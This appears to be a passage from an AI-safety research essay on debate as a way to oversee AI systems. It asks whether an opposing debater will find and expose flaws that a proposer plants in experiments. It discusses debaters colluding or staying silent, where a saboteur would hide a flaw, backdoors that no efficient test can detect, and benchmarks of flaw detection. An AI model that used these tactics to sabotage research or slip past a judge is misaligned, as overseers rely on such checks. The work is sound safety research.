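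This danger is smaller when the debaters' interests are exactly opposed. If each debater can reveal everything, each can guarantee itself at least what it would get from a fully informed judge. Neither can get more than that in a zero-sum game, because the gain would have to come out of what the other is guaranteed. The order of moves therefore cannot change what they get on average. A debate has this protection if either side can run a decisive follow-up experiment, but not if it is limited to one flawed experiment.

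Some experimental evidence suggests that competition also helps when senders move in sequence. In another paper titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) had participants play one game with a single sender and another with two senders, who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Single senders chose noisy signals, as the theory predicts, and receivers followed their suggestions. Two senders together revealed more information than a single sender did.

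Competition can also fail when the audience has too little time. *Can media pluralism be harmful to news quality* (Innocenti, 2021) models news media and finds that competition between sources with opposite biases lowers the quality of information when readers have limited attention. In the model, even unbiased, rational readers devote their attention to like-minded sources, which then have no incentive to provide valuable information. A debate can avoid part of this problem by making the judge hear both sides, though a judge with limited time still has to decide which objections to pursue.

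All the models of competing experiments assume that the judge knows how strongly each result supports each side, so in these models more evidence never leaves the judge worse informed. But when the judge followed the flawed test of the training method, correct verdicts fell from 700 to 550 in 1,000 disputes. The economic results are good evidence that the opponent has a motive to expose a bad design, but the models exclude the misreading that the opponent is supposed to correct.

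### Comparing two experts

Research on testing experts gives another reason to have an opponent. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of rain every day, and we want to test whether they understand the weather. Theorists have shown that, for a wide class of tests that every real expert would pass, a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass by randomising their forecasts in a clever way.

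Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), show that adding a second expert changes this. If one of the two knows the true probabilities and the other does not, a simple comparison of their forecasts can identify the informed one in a finite time. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day and the other gives it 0.5. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After sixteen rainy days and four dry ones, the ratio is

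1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47.

If the second forecaster knew the true probabilities, the first would get this far ahead at most about 1 time in 47. If their forecasts are nearly identical, the comparison cannot show which is better, but then it matters little whose forecast we use.

The comparison works only if at least one of the two experts is informed and they disagree about a series of observable events. In the dispute about deception, both debaters may correctly predict that the flawed test will find fewer deceptive answers. They disagree about what this means, so comparing their predictions would not help the judge.

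It would help to ask them about cases with known answers. Suppose that the proposer puts the test's false-alarm rate at 0.05 and the opponent puts it at 0.6. The trusted runner applies the test to ten methods known to be useless, and six pass. The likelihood ratio in favour of the opponent's figure is

(0.6/0.05)⁶ × (0.4/0.95)⁴ ≈ 94,000.

The judge can see which debater was right about the test without understanding the flaw. But as in any known-answer trial, the comparison may wrongly favour the proposer if the ten methods don't resemble the disputed one.

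### When the opponent would rather stay silent

An opponent has no reason to expose a flaw that helps it. Suppose the training method works and the proposer correctly says so, but mistakenly proposes the small-model test, which a working method passes only 35.5% of the time. The opponent wins 64.5% of the time if it says nothing. If it points out the mistake, the judge may order a full-sized test instead. A working method passes that test 95% of the time, so the opponent's chance of winning would fall to 5%. So the opponent stays silent, and the judge will probably reject a true claim.

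This affects honest mistakes more than deliberate ones. A proposer that can predict the result won't knowingly choose a test that it will lose. If the payoffs are zero-sum and the opponent can predict equally well, the opponent has a reason to object to a flawed test, because it loses whatever the proposer gains. An opponent that predicts less well may accept a rigged test because it wrongly expects to win. An opponent that is already losing may also welcome an unreliable test as a gamble. Kovařík and Carey note that a losing player sometimes complicates a game on purpose to make its outcome less certain.

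The opponent may also be using the same flaw. If its own evidence comes from the grader that overlooks omissions, attacking the grader weakens that evidence. In a single zero-sum debate, one debater should still expose a flaw that both know about, because whatever one loses from the exposure, the other gains, unless the effects cancel exactly.

An opponent that takes part in many debates against different rivals can do better by staying silent about a flaw in the grader. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Exposing the flaw might turn a loss into a win, a gain of 2. But suppose the judge then distrusts the grader in the next twenty debates, where the opponent could have gained 0.2 on average by exploiting it. The opponent would give up 4 in total to gain 2, so it does better to keep quiet. Training that rewards each debate separately gives a debater no direct reason to make this calculation,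 which is an argument for training it that way.

The rules of the debate can create a similar problem. Kovařík and Carey warn that without zero-sum payoffs, debaters may have reason to cover for each other, for example if both are penalised when a debate is inconclusive. Suppose each debater gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −0.5 for an inconclusive debate. If the opponent expects to lose 60% of the time when the flawed test goes ahead, its average payoff is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If exposing the flaw would leave the judge undecided, the opponent would get −0.5, so it prefers the flawed test. Developers could avoid this by making the payoffs zero-sum. An undecided debate could then be worth 0 to each side, and the opponent would do better by exposing the flaw.

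Zero-sum payoffs do not guarantee that the debaters have opposed aims, because a trained system may care about something other than the payoffs it was trained on. If the debaters are two copies of one model, both could want the same outcome, such as the release of a system that humans should reject. An opponent that cares more about this outcome than about winning will not expose a misleading experiment.

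How seriously to take this possibility depends partly on how hard it is to give very capable AI systems the aims their developers intend. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 discussion of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise such systems. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he expected the problem of giving AI the intended aims to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original debate proposal, indicated strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, developers cannot safely assume that an opponent rewarded for winning will want to win. On a more optimistic view, training is more likely to produce an opponent that does.

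Training can discourage silence, because an opponent wins by exposing a damaging flaw and loses by overlooking it. But this works only if opponents sometimes object. If no opponent objects to the grader in 10,000 training debates, there is no successful objection to it for training to reinforce.

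## Whether the opponent can find the flaw

To expose a misleading design, the opponent must first find its flaw. The proposer chose the flaw and knows where it is, but the opponent sees only the finished plan, nearly all of which may be sound.

### The arithmetic of searching

A design choice is load-bearing if getting it wrong would change what the result shows. The test of the training method might have 200 such choices, from the wording of the questions and the length of the training run to the grader's instructions and the rule for discarding answers. Suppose the opponent can properly check only 20 of them and always recognises a flaw in a choice it checks. If the proposer has planted a flaw in one choice and the opponent has no idea which, the opponent has a 20/200, or 10%, chance of finding it.

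If the design has ten independent flaws, each escapes with probability 0.9, and the opponent finds at least one with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A careless researcher is much easier to catch than a careful saboteur, who needs only one flaw large enough to decide the result.

In the running example, a proposer with a false claim does better with the flawed test unless the opponent exposes the flaw at least 11 times in 12. To find a single flaw that often by blind search, the opponent would have to check 184 of the 200 choices.

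The opponent will usually have some idea where to look. If it correctly estimates an 80% chance that the flaw is among the 40 choices that concern scoring, checking 20 of those gives it a 0.8 × 20/40 = 40% chance of finding the flaw. But some choices take far more work to check than others. A simple program can compare two settings files in a second, while finding out whether a small model is a fair substitute for a large one may take several training runs. A proposer that understands this will put the flaw in a choice that takes a lot of work to check.

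### When a penalty would deter the proposer

A low chance of detection can still deter if the punishment is severe. Let d be the probability that the opponent finds the flaw, and suppose for now that the judge always accepts the objection. Let G be what the proposer gains, compared with offering a sound design, if the flaw escapes, and P what it loses by the same comparison if the opponent finds it. On average the flawed design gains the proposer

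(1 − d) × G − d × P,

so the proposer is better off with a sound design when d × P is greater than (1 − d) × G. At a detection probability of 10%, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain. At 65%, a little over half the gain is enough.

In the running example, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. An undetected flaw raises the proposer's chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.6, so G is 0.55. Losing the debate is a weak punishment because a proposer with a false claim would probably have lost anyway, and exposure only removes its 0.05 chance of winning. At a detection probability of 10%, P would have to exceed 4.95, so the proposer would have to lose the debate and receive a further penalty worth about 4.9 wins. Honest proposers who make mistakes would also receive that penalty, so the debate rules would have to specify when it applies.

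### Where a copy would have put the flaw

The opponent may not have to search blindly, because it may know very well how the proposer thinks. If the debaters are two copies of one model, the opponent can work out which flaw it would have planted in this design, for this judge, and check for that flaw first. If both copies always choose the same hiding place, the opponent finds the flaw on its first attempt. This is a good reason for optimism about the second premise, because a more cunning proposer also faces a more cunning opponent.

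Knowing the proposer also reduces the number of choices the opponent needs to check. Of the 200 choices, perhaps only 30 could contain a flaw large enough to decide the result and obscure enough for the judge to miss. An opponent that can list those 30 and check 20 of them finds the flaw with probability 20/30, or 67%. If there were only 20, it would always find the flaw.

A proposer can defend itself by choosing at random. Suppose that the model, when it plants a flaw, picks one of ten favourite choices half the time and any of the other 190 otherwise. The opponent does best to check the ten favourites and ten others, and succeeds with probability

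0.5 + 0.5 × 10/190 ≈ 0.53.

But a proposer that keeps losing this way has reason to spread its flaws more evenly. If it picks among all 200 with equal probability, the copy's chance of finding the flaw falls back to 10%, even though the copy knows the odds perfectly.

The proposer may also have private data from pilot experiments. In Buhl and colleagues' safety case, for example, one copy of the AI works in a datacentre. That copy could try a thousand styles of punctuation and learn which one makes a particular model terse. Another copy with the same training could not discover this by introspection. It would need the pilot records or the computing power to repeat the pilots. This problem does not arise in Kovařík and Carey's game, because both debaters see the whole world.

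Two copies are also likely to share blind spots. If both wrongly believe that small models respond to training as large ones do, the proposer may offer the small-model test in good faith and the opponent will accept it. Training could then reinforce the mistake. A proposer that wins whenever it offers a certain kind of design will offer it more often, whether or not it knows why the design wins, and its copy will be no better able to explain the flaw.

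Red teams try to break a developer's safeguards against misuse before criminals do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two are less likely to overlook the same things. It also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. Developers could likewise train the opponent separately from the proposer and give it a larger budget. A separately trained opponent would be worse at guessing where the proposer hides things, though, so it might be best to have one opponent that is trained separately and one that isn't.

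### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Sometimes the proposer does not know where the flaw is either. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The paper calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has many steps, only a few of them are faulty, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

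Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that finding its prime factors is impractical. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks some number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a quick test that the number has factors, so one of these two statements must be false. But the honest debater can't reliably say which one, because anyone who could do so for any X could use the answers to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate, because the judge might notice how much easier the honest proof is to check. They were more worried about the physics questions they had studied. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every one of them, and the judge could not distinguish it from an honest one.

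A debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. It picks a statement that would probably be true if its answer were right but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues from that statement to the answer. It repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong and ten such statements are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains a false statement.

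A proposer could privately try many experimental designs and keep one that supports its false claim, for example that a useless training method works. An opponent that knows the method is useless and can predict a positive result may conclude that the design is faulty without being able to say how. To the judge, this opponent sounds just like a debater who is about to lose and has run out of arguments.

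Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if checking it at random would reveal a flaw. That is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough that only many flaws together could make it wrong. In the example with 200 choices, the opponent has a 65% chance of finding at least one flaw if there are ten, but only a 10% chance if there is one.

One helpful difference between experiments and these arguments is that a proposer that planted a flaw knows where it is, and cross-examination may reveal it. Barnes and Christiano's rules include saving a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, so the other side can question the copy later and quote any contradictions. Questioning will reveal less if the proposer does not know what is wrong with its own design.

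The other difference is that the judge can try an experiment on cases with known answers. Such a trial can show that a design is faulty before anyone has located the flaw, just as the quick primality test shows that RSA-2048 has factors without finding any of them. A long chain of reasoning can rarely be checked this way.

### Flaws that no efficient test detects

If an experiment uses a trained AI model as an instrument, the flaw can be inside the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank tests the model on new cases and finds it accurate, but the company has built in a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can get the model to approve any application by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last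 digits of the amount requested.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, both of which assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and uses digital signature cryptography. Someone who can only submit inputs to the original and altered models has no computationally feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. This result gives no guarantee against someone who can look inside the model.

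The second result holds even when the tester has a complete description of the model and its data, but it covers only particular kinds of simple model, such as networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can then detect whether the model has a backdoor.

These results weaken the argument that an opponent of equal ability would find the flaw. A copy of the proposer may be just as capable, but without the key it is in the same position as the bank. If the proposer trained the grader, the grader could rate ordinary answers accurately, pass every calibration test and still misrate altered answers.

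The proposer would still have to get altered answers to the grader. It could do this easily in an experiment where it supplies the test items, because it could alter them beforehand. In the dispute about deception, the models generate the answers during the experiment, so the design would need a step that changes them. A straightforward program for that step would have to contain the key, where the opponent could find it. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that someone who can inspect the model can probably detect backdoors planted through tampered training data. Their proofs do not show that a proposer could hide a backdoor inside a large language model from such an inspector.

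The remedies they discuss do not depend on finding the backdoor. If the training method is standard, the buyer can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company followed the method. This is much harder when the company provides expertise as well as computing power, as a superhuman proposer would. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the secret alterations are. Training the model for a few more steps may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. The trusted runner can avoid much of the problem by using a grader that the proposer did not help make.

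### Debate rules that make the search easier

Theorists have tried to design debates in which an honest debater does not have to search harder than a dishonest one. In work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem alone would take, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. For a problem that takes T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the reasoning is.

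In return, the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that a careful person could check. A proposer would have to justify all 200 design choices, and the opponent would have to be able to check every justification to find the faulty step. In the invented example, the opponent can check only 20. Some justifications may also be impossible to write out. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A researcher's sense that a small model is a fair substitute for a large one may be this kind of knowledge.

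A later protocol, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), removes the need to locate the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each of these is to be true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. This repeats until the claims are small enough for a person to judge directly. If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the error.

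Suppose one of 200 smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 1/200 probability of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only half a percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. The opponent can therefore win by indicating that one of the claims is false, without identifying which.

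This works better for some kinds of claims than others, because an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts cannot add up to a large error about the whole. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Li and colleagues' example is the claim that most studies support a conclusion. For a claim like this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 when two-thirds of the studies support the conclusion, regardless of how many studies there are.

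A design that fails if any one of its 200 choices is wrong is far less stable. If each choice has a probability ε of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the design fails with probability 200ε, so ρ is 200. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as ρ grows. If the opponent challenged claims at random instead, adding claims to each round would shrink the advantage of honesty in the same way. The new rules therefore help only when ρ is well below the number of claims per round, and for this design both are 200.

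The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false. This protects the judge from misleading designs, but it also rules out sound experiments that depend on every detail being right. A proposer with a true claim would do better to offer evidence that still holds if any one part fails, such as several tests with different graders and models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who supplies so many tests that a reviewer can accept the code despite doubts about any one of them.

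The guarantee has other conditions. An honest prover must know the answer to every smaller claim it might have to defend. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round. It is multiplied by 64 for two claims and by about a billion for ten, so a debate about 200 choices would need many rounds with a few claims each. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its method of constructing one needs the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The proof also assumes that the estimator can consult the prover's strategy many times, as a copy of the prover might. A prover with pilot data that the estimator cannot consult would violate that assumption.

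The result holds on average over many debates but does not guarantee a correct verdict in each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 after finding that their original definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. They still consider systematic errors by the human judge an open problem.

### Testing AI models on planted flaws

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well AI models recognise flawed experiments. It contains 1,858 pairs of experimental designs based on 981 papers from leading machine-learning conferences. One design in each pair describes a published experiment, and the other is a copy in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 planned and inserted one methodological flaw. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes only 2% of the text.

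The flaws fall into eight types, most of which resemble the designs a misleading proposer might use. Confounded comparisons are the largest type described in detail, with 20.5% of the pairs. Unfair comparisons give one side an advantage, such as more tuning. Some designs break an auxiliary assumption, either by removing the situation in which the tested mechanism would be useful or by relying on a theorem whose conditions no longer hold. Others measure something that does not match the claim, or give the method information it should not have, such as the test answers. The remaining two types are degenerate comparisons and circular evaluations.

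Each model saw the research question and both designs, and had to choose the more methodologically sound one. It did this twice, with the designs in opposite orders, and received credit only if it chose the original both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but declined to answer 7.8% of pairs in at least one order.

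The order in which Opus 4.6 saw the two designs often affected its choice. It chose the original in both orders for 43% of the pairs and in only one order for another 47%. To check whether the successes in only one order were lucky guesses, Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare Opus 4.6's reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. In 92% of these cases, Opus 4.6 had correctly identified the flaw and why it mattered, yet it chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

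Opus 4.6 had planted the flaws itself, so these figures are also weak evidence against relying on copies. The model could usually recognise its own kind of flaw with the sound version beside it, but not reliably enough to choose the right design in both orders. The evidence is weak because nobody asked the model where it would have hidden a flaw, and because the benchmark leaves out pairs that a group of models had found easy.

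An opponent in a debate will not have a sound version for comparison, and Ebadian and colleagues note that a model shown two nearly identical designs hardly has to find the flaw. They therefore ran a second test on 1,000 of the pairs, in which a model scored each design from 0 to 100 without seeing the other. The model succeeded if it gave the original the higher average score. Opus 5 succeeded on 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparable figure when it saw both designs, in a single order, was above 85%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it saw one design at a time.

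On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better again when told its type, which brought the largest further gain for both models. A debater assigned to attack a design already has reason to suspect a flaw, so the basic test may underestimate how well it would do. However, nobody will tell it the type of flaw. Separate written reviews of the two designs also helped, and so did more time to reason, although the added time had diminishing returns. Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

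When the models chose the flawed design, they often gave reasons that a proposer could exploit. They treated extra detail as a sign of rigour and common practice as proof of validity. One excused an information leak because the design disclosed it. Models also repeated the flawed design's justification, misremembered the published paper, or argued against a feature when the designs were presented in one order and for it when the order was reversed. In many of these cases the model noticed the relevant issue but gave it too little weight, so the failure was partly in judging flaws rather than in finding them.

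Some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been correct answers. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs and judged the planted flaw to be real and important in 166. The reviewed pairs were unusually hard. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, give or take about five percentage points. A reviewer who got every valid pair right and guessed at the rest would score only about 90%. A third of the reviewed pairs that three leading models had all failed did not contain a clear flaw. The reviewers thought most of the disputed edits were defensible changes to the experiment.

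The benchmark tests neither debate nor a superhuman proposer. Nobody defends the flawed design, answers objections or chooses a flaw that a particular judge will miss, and the model that planted the flaws is weaker than the best models that looked for them. Real designs may also contain several interacting flaws, or flaws that only an experiment could reveal. Ebadian and colleagues therefore regard their accuracy figures as optimistic for real oversight, although leaving out the easy pairs lowers the figures. The results show that finding and recognising flaws is already unreliable when nobody is trying to make it difficult.

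### Searching whole papers

Other benchmarks come closer to testing the opponent's search. FLAWS (Xi and colleagues, 2025) inserts errors that invalidate a claim into scientific papers, and a model must identify and locate each error. PaperAudit-Bench (Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests error detection in long machine-learning papers. Ebadian and colleagues point out that these tasks require a model to audit a whole paper, whereas Tampered ML isolates the judgement about one changed choice. An opponent needs both skills, and a model could do well on one kind of task and badly on the other.

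Medical journals tried similar tests on human reviewers decades earlier. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports helped them find more.

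In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later analysis covered three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added and each read by between 418 and 522 reviewers. The reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors. Training seems to make little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

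These reviewers found about a quarter to a third of the errors, so they would probably have missed a single flaw of average difficulty. They may also have had less time than an AI opponent and had no reward for proving the paper wrong. On the other hand, the researchers did not choose errors that these reviewers would overlook. If each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding a flaw, it would take nine of them to reach the 92% chance of detection that would deter the proposer in the running example. If they tended to miss the same flaws, nine would not be enough.

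## Whether the judge can tell a sound objection from a false one

An opponent that has found a flaw must still convince a judge who could not have found it alone. The third premise is that the opponent can state its objection in a form the judge can check, and the fourth is that the judge gives the objection due weight. Both are harder to satisfy because an opponent rewarded for winning will also object to sound designs.

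### When every design draws an objection

An opponent defending the wrong answer may expect a sound experiment to show that the answer is wrong, so it gains by persuading the judge that the design is flawed. If the opponent objects whether or not there is a flaw, the fact that it objected is not evidence of a flaw (the likelihood ratio is 1), and the judge has to assess the content of the objection.

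Suppose 30% of designs are flawed. The opponent objects to every design and names the real flaw whenever there is one. The judge accepts 80% of true objections and 25% of false ones, and rejects a design after accepting an objection to it. The expected counts for 1,000 designs are as follows.

| | Flawed designs | Sound designs | All designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects the design | 240 | 175 | 415 |
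| Judge accepts the design | 60 | 525 | 585 |

The judge rejected 415 designs, of which 175 (42%) were sound, and accepted 585, of which 60 (10%) were flawed. Without an opponent, the judge would have accepted all 1,000, and 30% would have been flawed. The objections helped a good deal, but they also led the judge to reject a quarter of the sound experiments.

A judge who upheld objections more readily would catch more flaws but also reject more sound designs. If the judge upheld 95% of true objections and 60% of false ones, only 5% of accepted designs would be flawed, but 60% of rejected designs would be sound. Whether a more or less receptive judge is better depends on whether the proposer can easily offer another experiment.

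The figures also assume that the opponent always finds the flaw. If it finds the flaw in only half of the flawed designs and raises a false objection to the rest, the judge rejects 52.5% of flawed designs instead of 80%. About 21% of accepted designs are then flawed, and more than half of rejected designs are sound.

As flawed designs become rarer, false objections make up a larger share of successful objections. If proposers learned to offer flawed designs only 5% of the time, the judge would reject 40 flawed designs and about 238 sound ones, so 86% of rejected designs would be sound. A judge who noticed this might start to ignore objections, and proposers would then benefit from offering flawed designs again.

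The judge's errors also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the proposer that falsely claims the training method makes the model less deceptive loses whenever the judge rejects its design. It wins 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the time with the flawed test and 0.05 × 0.75 = 3.75% with a sound one, so it still does better with the flawed test. To change this, the judge would have to accept almost 94% of true objections. If the judge never accepted a false objection, 92% would be enough, because the proposer would win more often with a sound design.

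The opponent's confidence is unlikely to help the judge much. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models detect errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The best model detected 99% of errors in papers with a single error. That figure does not measure false objections, since a model that objected to everything would detect 100%. The models' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show when a result no longer needed human checking. A debater rewarded for winning would also have a reason to sound confident about every objection.

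### Objections the judge can check

The judge can check some objections with almost no trust in the opponent. In the dispute about deception, if the opponent says that only the treated model is instructed to answer briefly, the judge can compare the two settings files.

The opponent might also say that the proposer has miscalculated. Suppose the proposer plans to ask each model only fifty questions and claims that a useless training method would pass the test once in twenty times. If both models deceive in 20% of their answers, chance alone will produce a drop of at least one-fifth, which is enough to pass, about three times in ten. A judge who cannot do this calculation can use an ordinary statistics program.

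Other objections depend on what the debaters know about the world, such as the objection that a difference in punctuation makes one model terse. The judge can see the difference but not whether it matters, so a false objection can look the same as a sound one. For instance, the opponent might correctly point out that the two models receive their questions in different orders, then invent the claim that this model is more honest when the easy ones come first.

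An opponent will rarely run out of such differences to point to, and it doesn't have to lie about anything the judge can look up. A rule that penalises false objections would also need a way to identify them.

The judge can sometimes make an objection checkable by asking what it predicts. If the objection is that punctuation makes the model terse, the trusted runner can ask the model a hundred questions in both styles of punctuation and compare the lengths of the answers. This test takes few resources, but checking the objection that a small model is a poor substitute for a large one would take far more. The opponent may raise several objections of that second kind when the judge has the resources to test only one.

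People who know a piece of research well may value criticism of it differently from an AI judge. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havránek and Iršová (2026) asked the researchers who wrote 44 economics meta-analyses to rank AI-written reports on their own papers. Those who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it above the AI reports and never put it last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always put the journal's report last. The rankings measured the reports' usefulness rather than whether their criticisms were true, and the researchers may have had other reasons to favour a report that preceded publication. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about letting an AI judge decide which criticisms of an experiment matter.

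### Giving a true objection its due weight

The judge may believe an objection and still make the wrong decision. In the running example, the judge thinks a useless method would pass the flawed test 5% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Suppose the opponent explains that the scoring overlooks some deception, and the judge raises the estimate to 20%. After a positive result, the judge would calculate

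0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

and still decide for the proposer. The opponent wins only if it persuades the judge that the false-alarm rate is above about 39%. Ebadian and colleagues' tests on planted flaws suggest that AI judges may well fall short here, since the models often named a flaw and then excused it.

An opponent can also exaggerate a small flaw. If a minor defect raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%, a positive result should still raise the claim's probability to 0.83. If the opponent persuades the judge that the rate is 40%, the judge will put the probability at 0.49 and the opponent will win. The judge could confirm that the defect exists and still be misled, because the objection is false only about how much the defect matters.

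### When the critic is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests how well AI judges use criticism. One copy of a stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and explained why, and a weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge heard only the first copy defending its answer. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't get a high score by accepting everything.

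The study used five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of them and had no measurable effect in the other two. One of the three gains fell from 14 to about 7 points when the judge received simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, the judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and their rate of rejecting right ones hardly changed.

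Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong and the judge verified the critic's claims rather than summarising them. In one unsuccessful pairing, transcript reviewers found that the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with one. The study had only five pairings, and the three successful ones also used the most capable models, so it could not fully separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability.

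*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's account of their own experiments, gives an example of a judge successfully checking an objection. The problem was to decide whether a tree diagram with a given number of points could have subtree sizes that add up to a given total. The solution accepted some totals that are too small. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the solution. The critic supplied a counterexample: with three points, the smallest possible total is 5, so a total of 3 is impossible. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

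In another example, a program gave the right output for every positive whole number but failed at 0. The critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly described the program as having a special case for 0, and rejected the objection with high confidence. The judge could have checked the objection by reading a few lines of code, so a judge may fail to check an objection properly even when it is stated in checkable form.

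Telling judges to be more sceptical did not reliably help. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the solver's defence and work through an example independently. When both debaters correctly said that a solution was right, one judge sometimes invented a counterexample, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected the solution. Removing the sceptical instructions raised this judge's consultancy score by about 8 points and left its debate score almost unchanged.

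Later rounds of debate had no measurable effect. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw only the solution and the first critique. The study measured single verdicts without training on them, so it leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

These results are encouraging about true objections but provide much less evidence about false ones. The critic could agree with the solution, and when it was wrong, it had usually approved a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it, a level they could have reached by following its opinion.

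An update from June 2026 suggests that judges often accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' recall, the share of relevant cases a judge identifies. In one of the successful pairings, it fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems on which the critic errs are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain part of the fall. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify it. A reader objected that this was not adversarial debate, and they agreed. A judge that follows the critic will do well if the critic is honest and competent, but will reject every sound design if the critic always objects.

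The update also added maths problems. A judge from the gpt-oss family scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with no defence or criticism. The critic may have done little more here than undo the harm from the one-sided defence.

A program can check the answers to all these tasks. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will also expose flaws such as a hidden confound in an experiment, but they call this a hypothesis that their results do not establish.

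*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026), a research note, found that debate gave little or no benefit over a lone AI judge for identifying deliberately flawed research. The work is unfinished, so the result may change.

### When the critic is rewarded for winning

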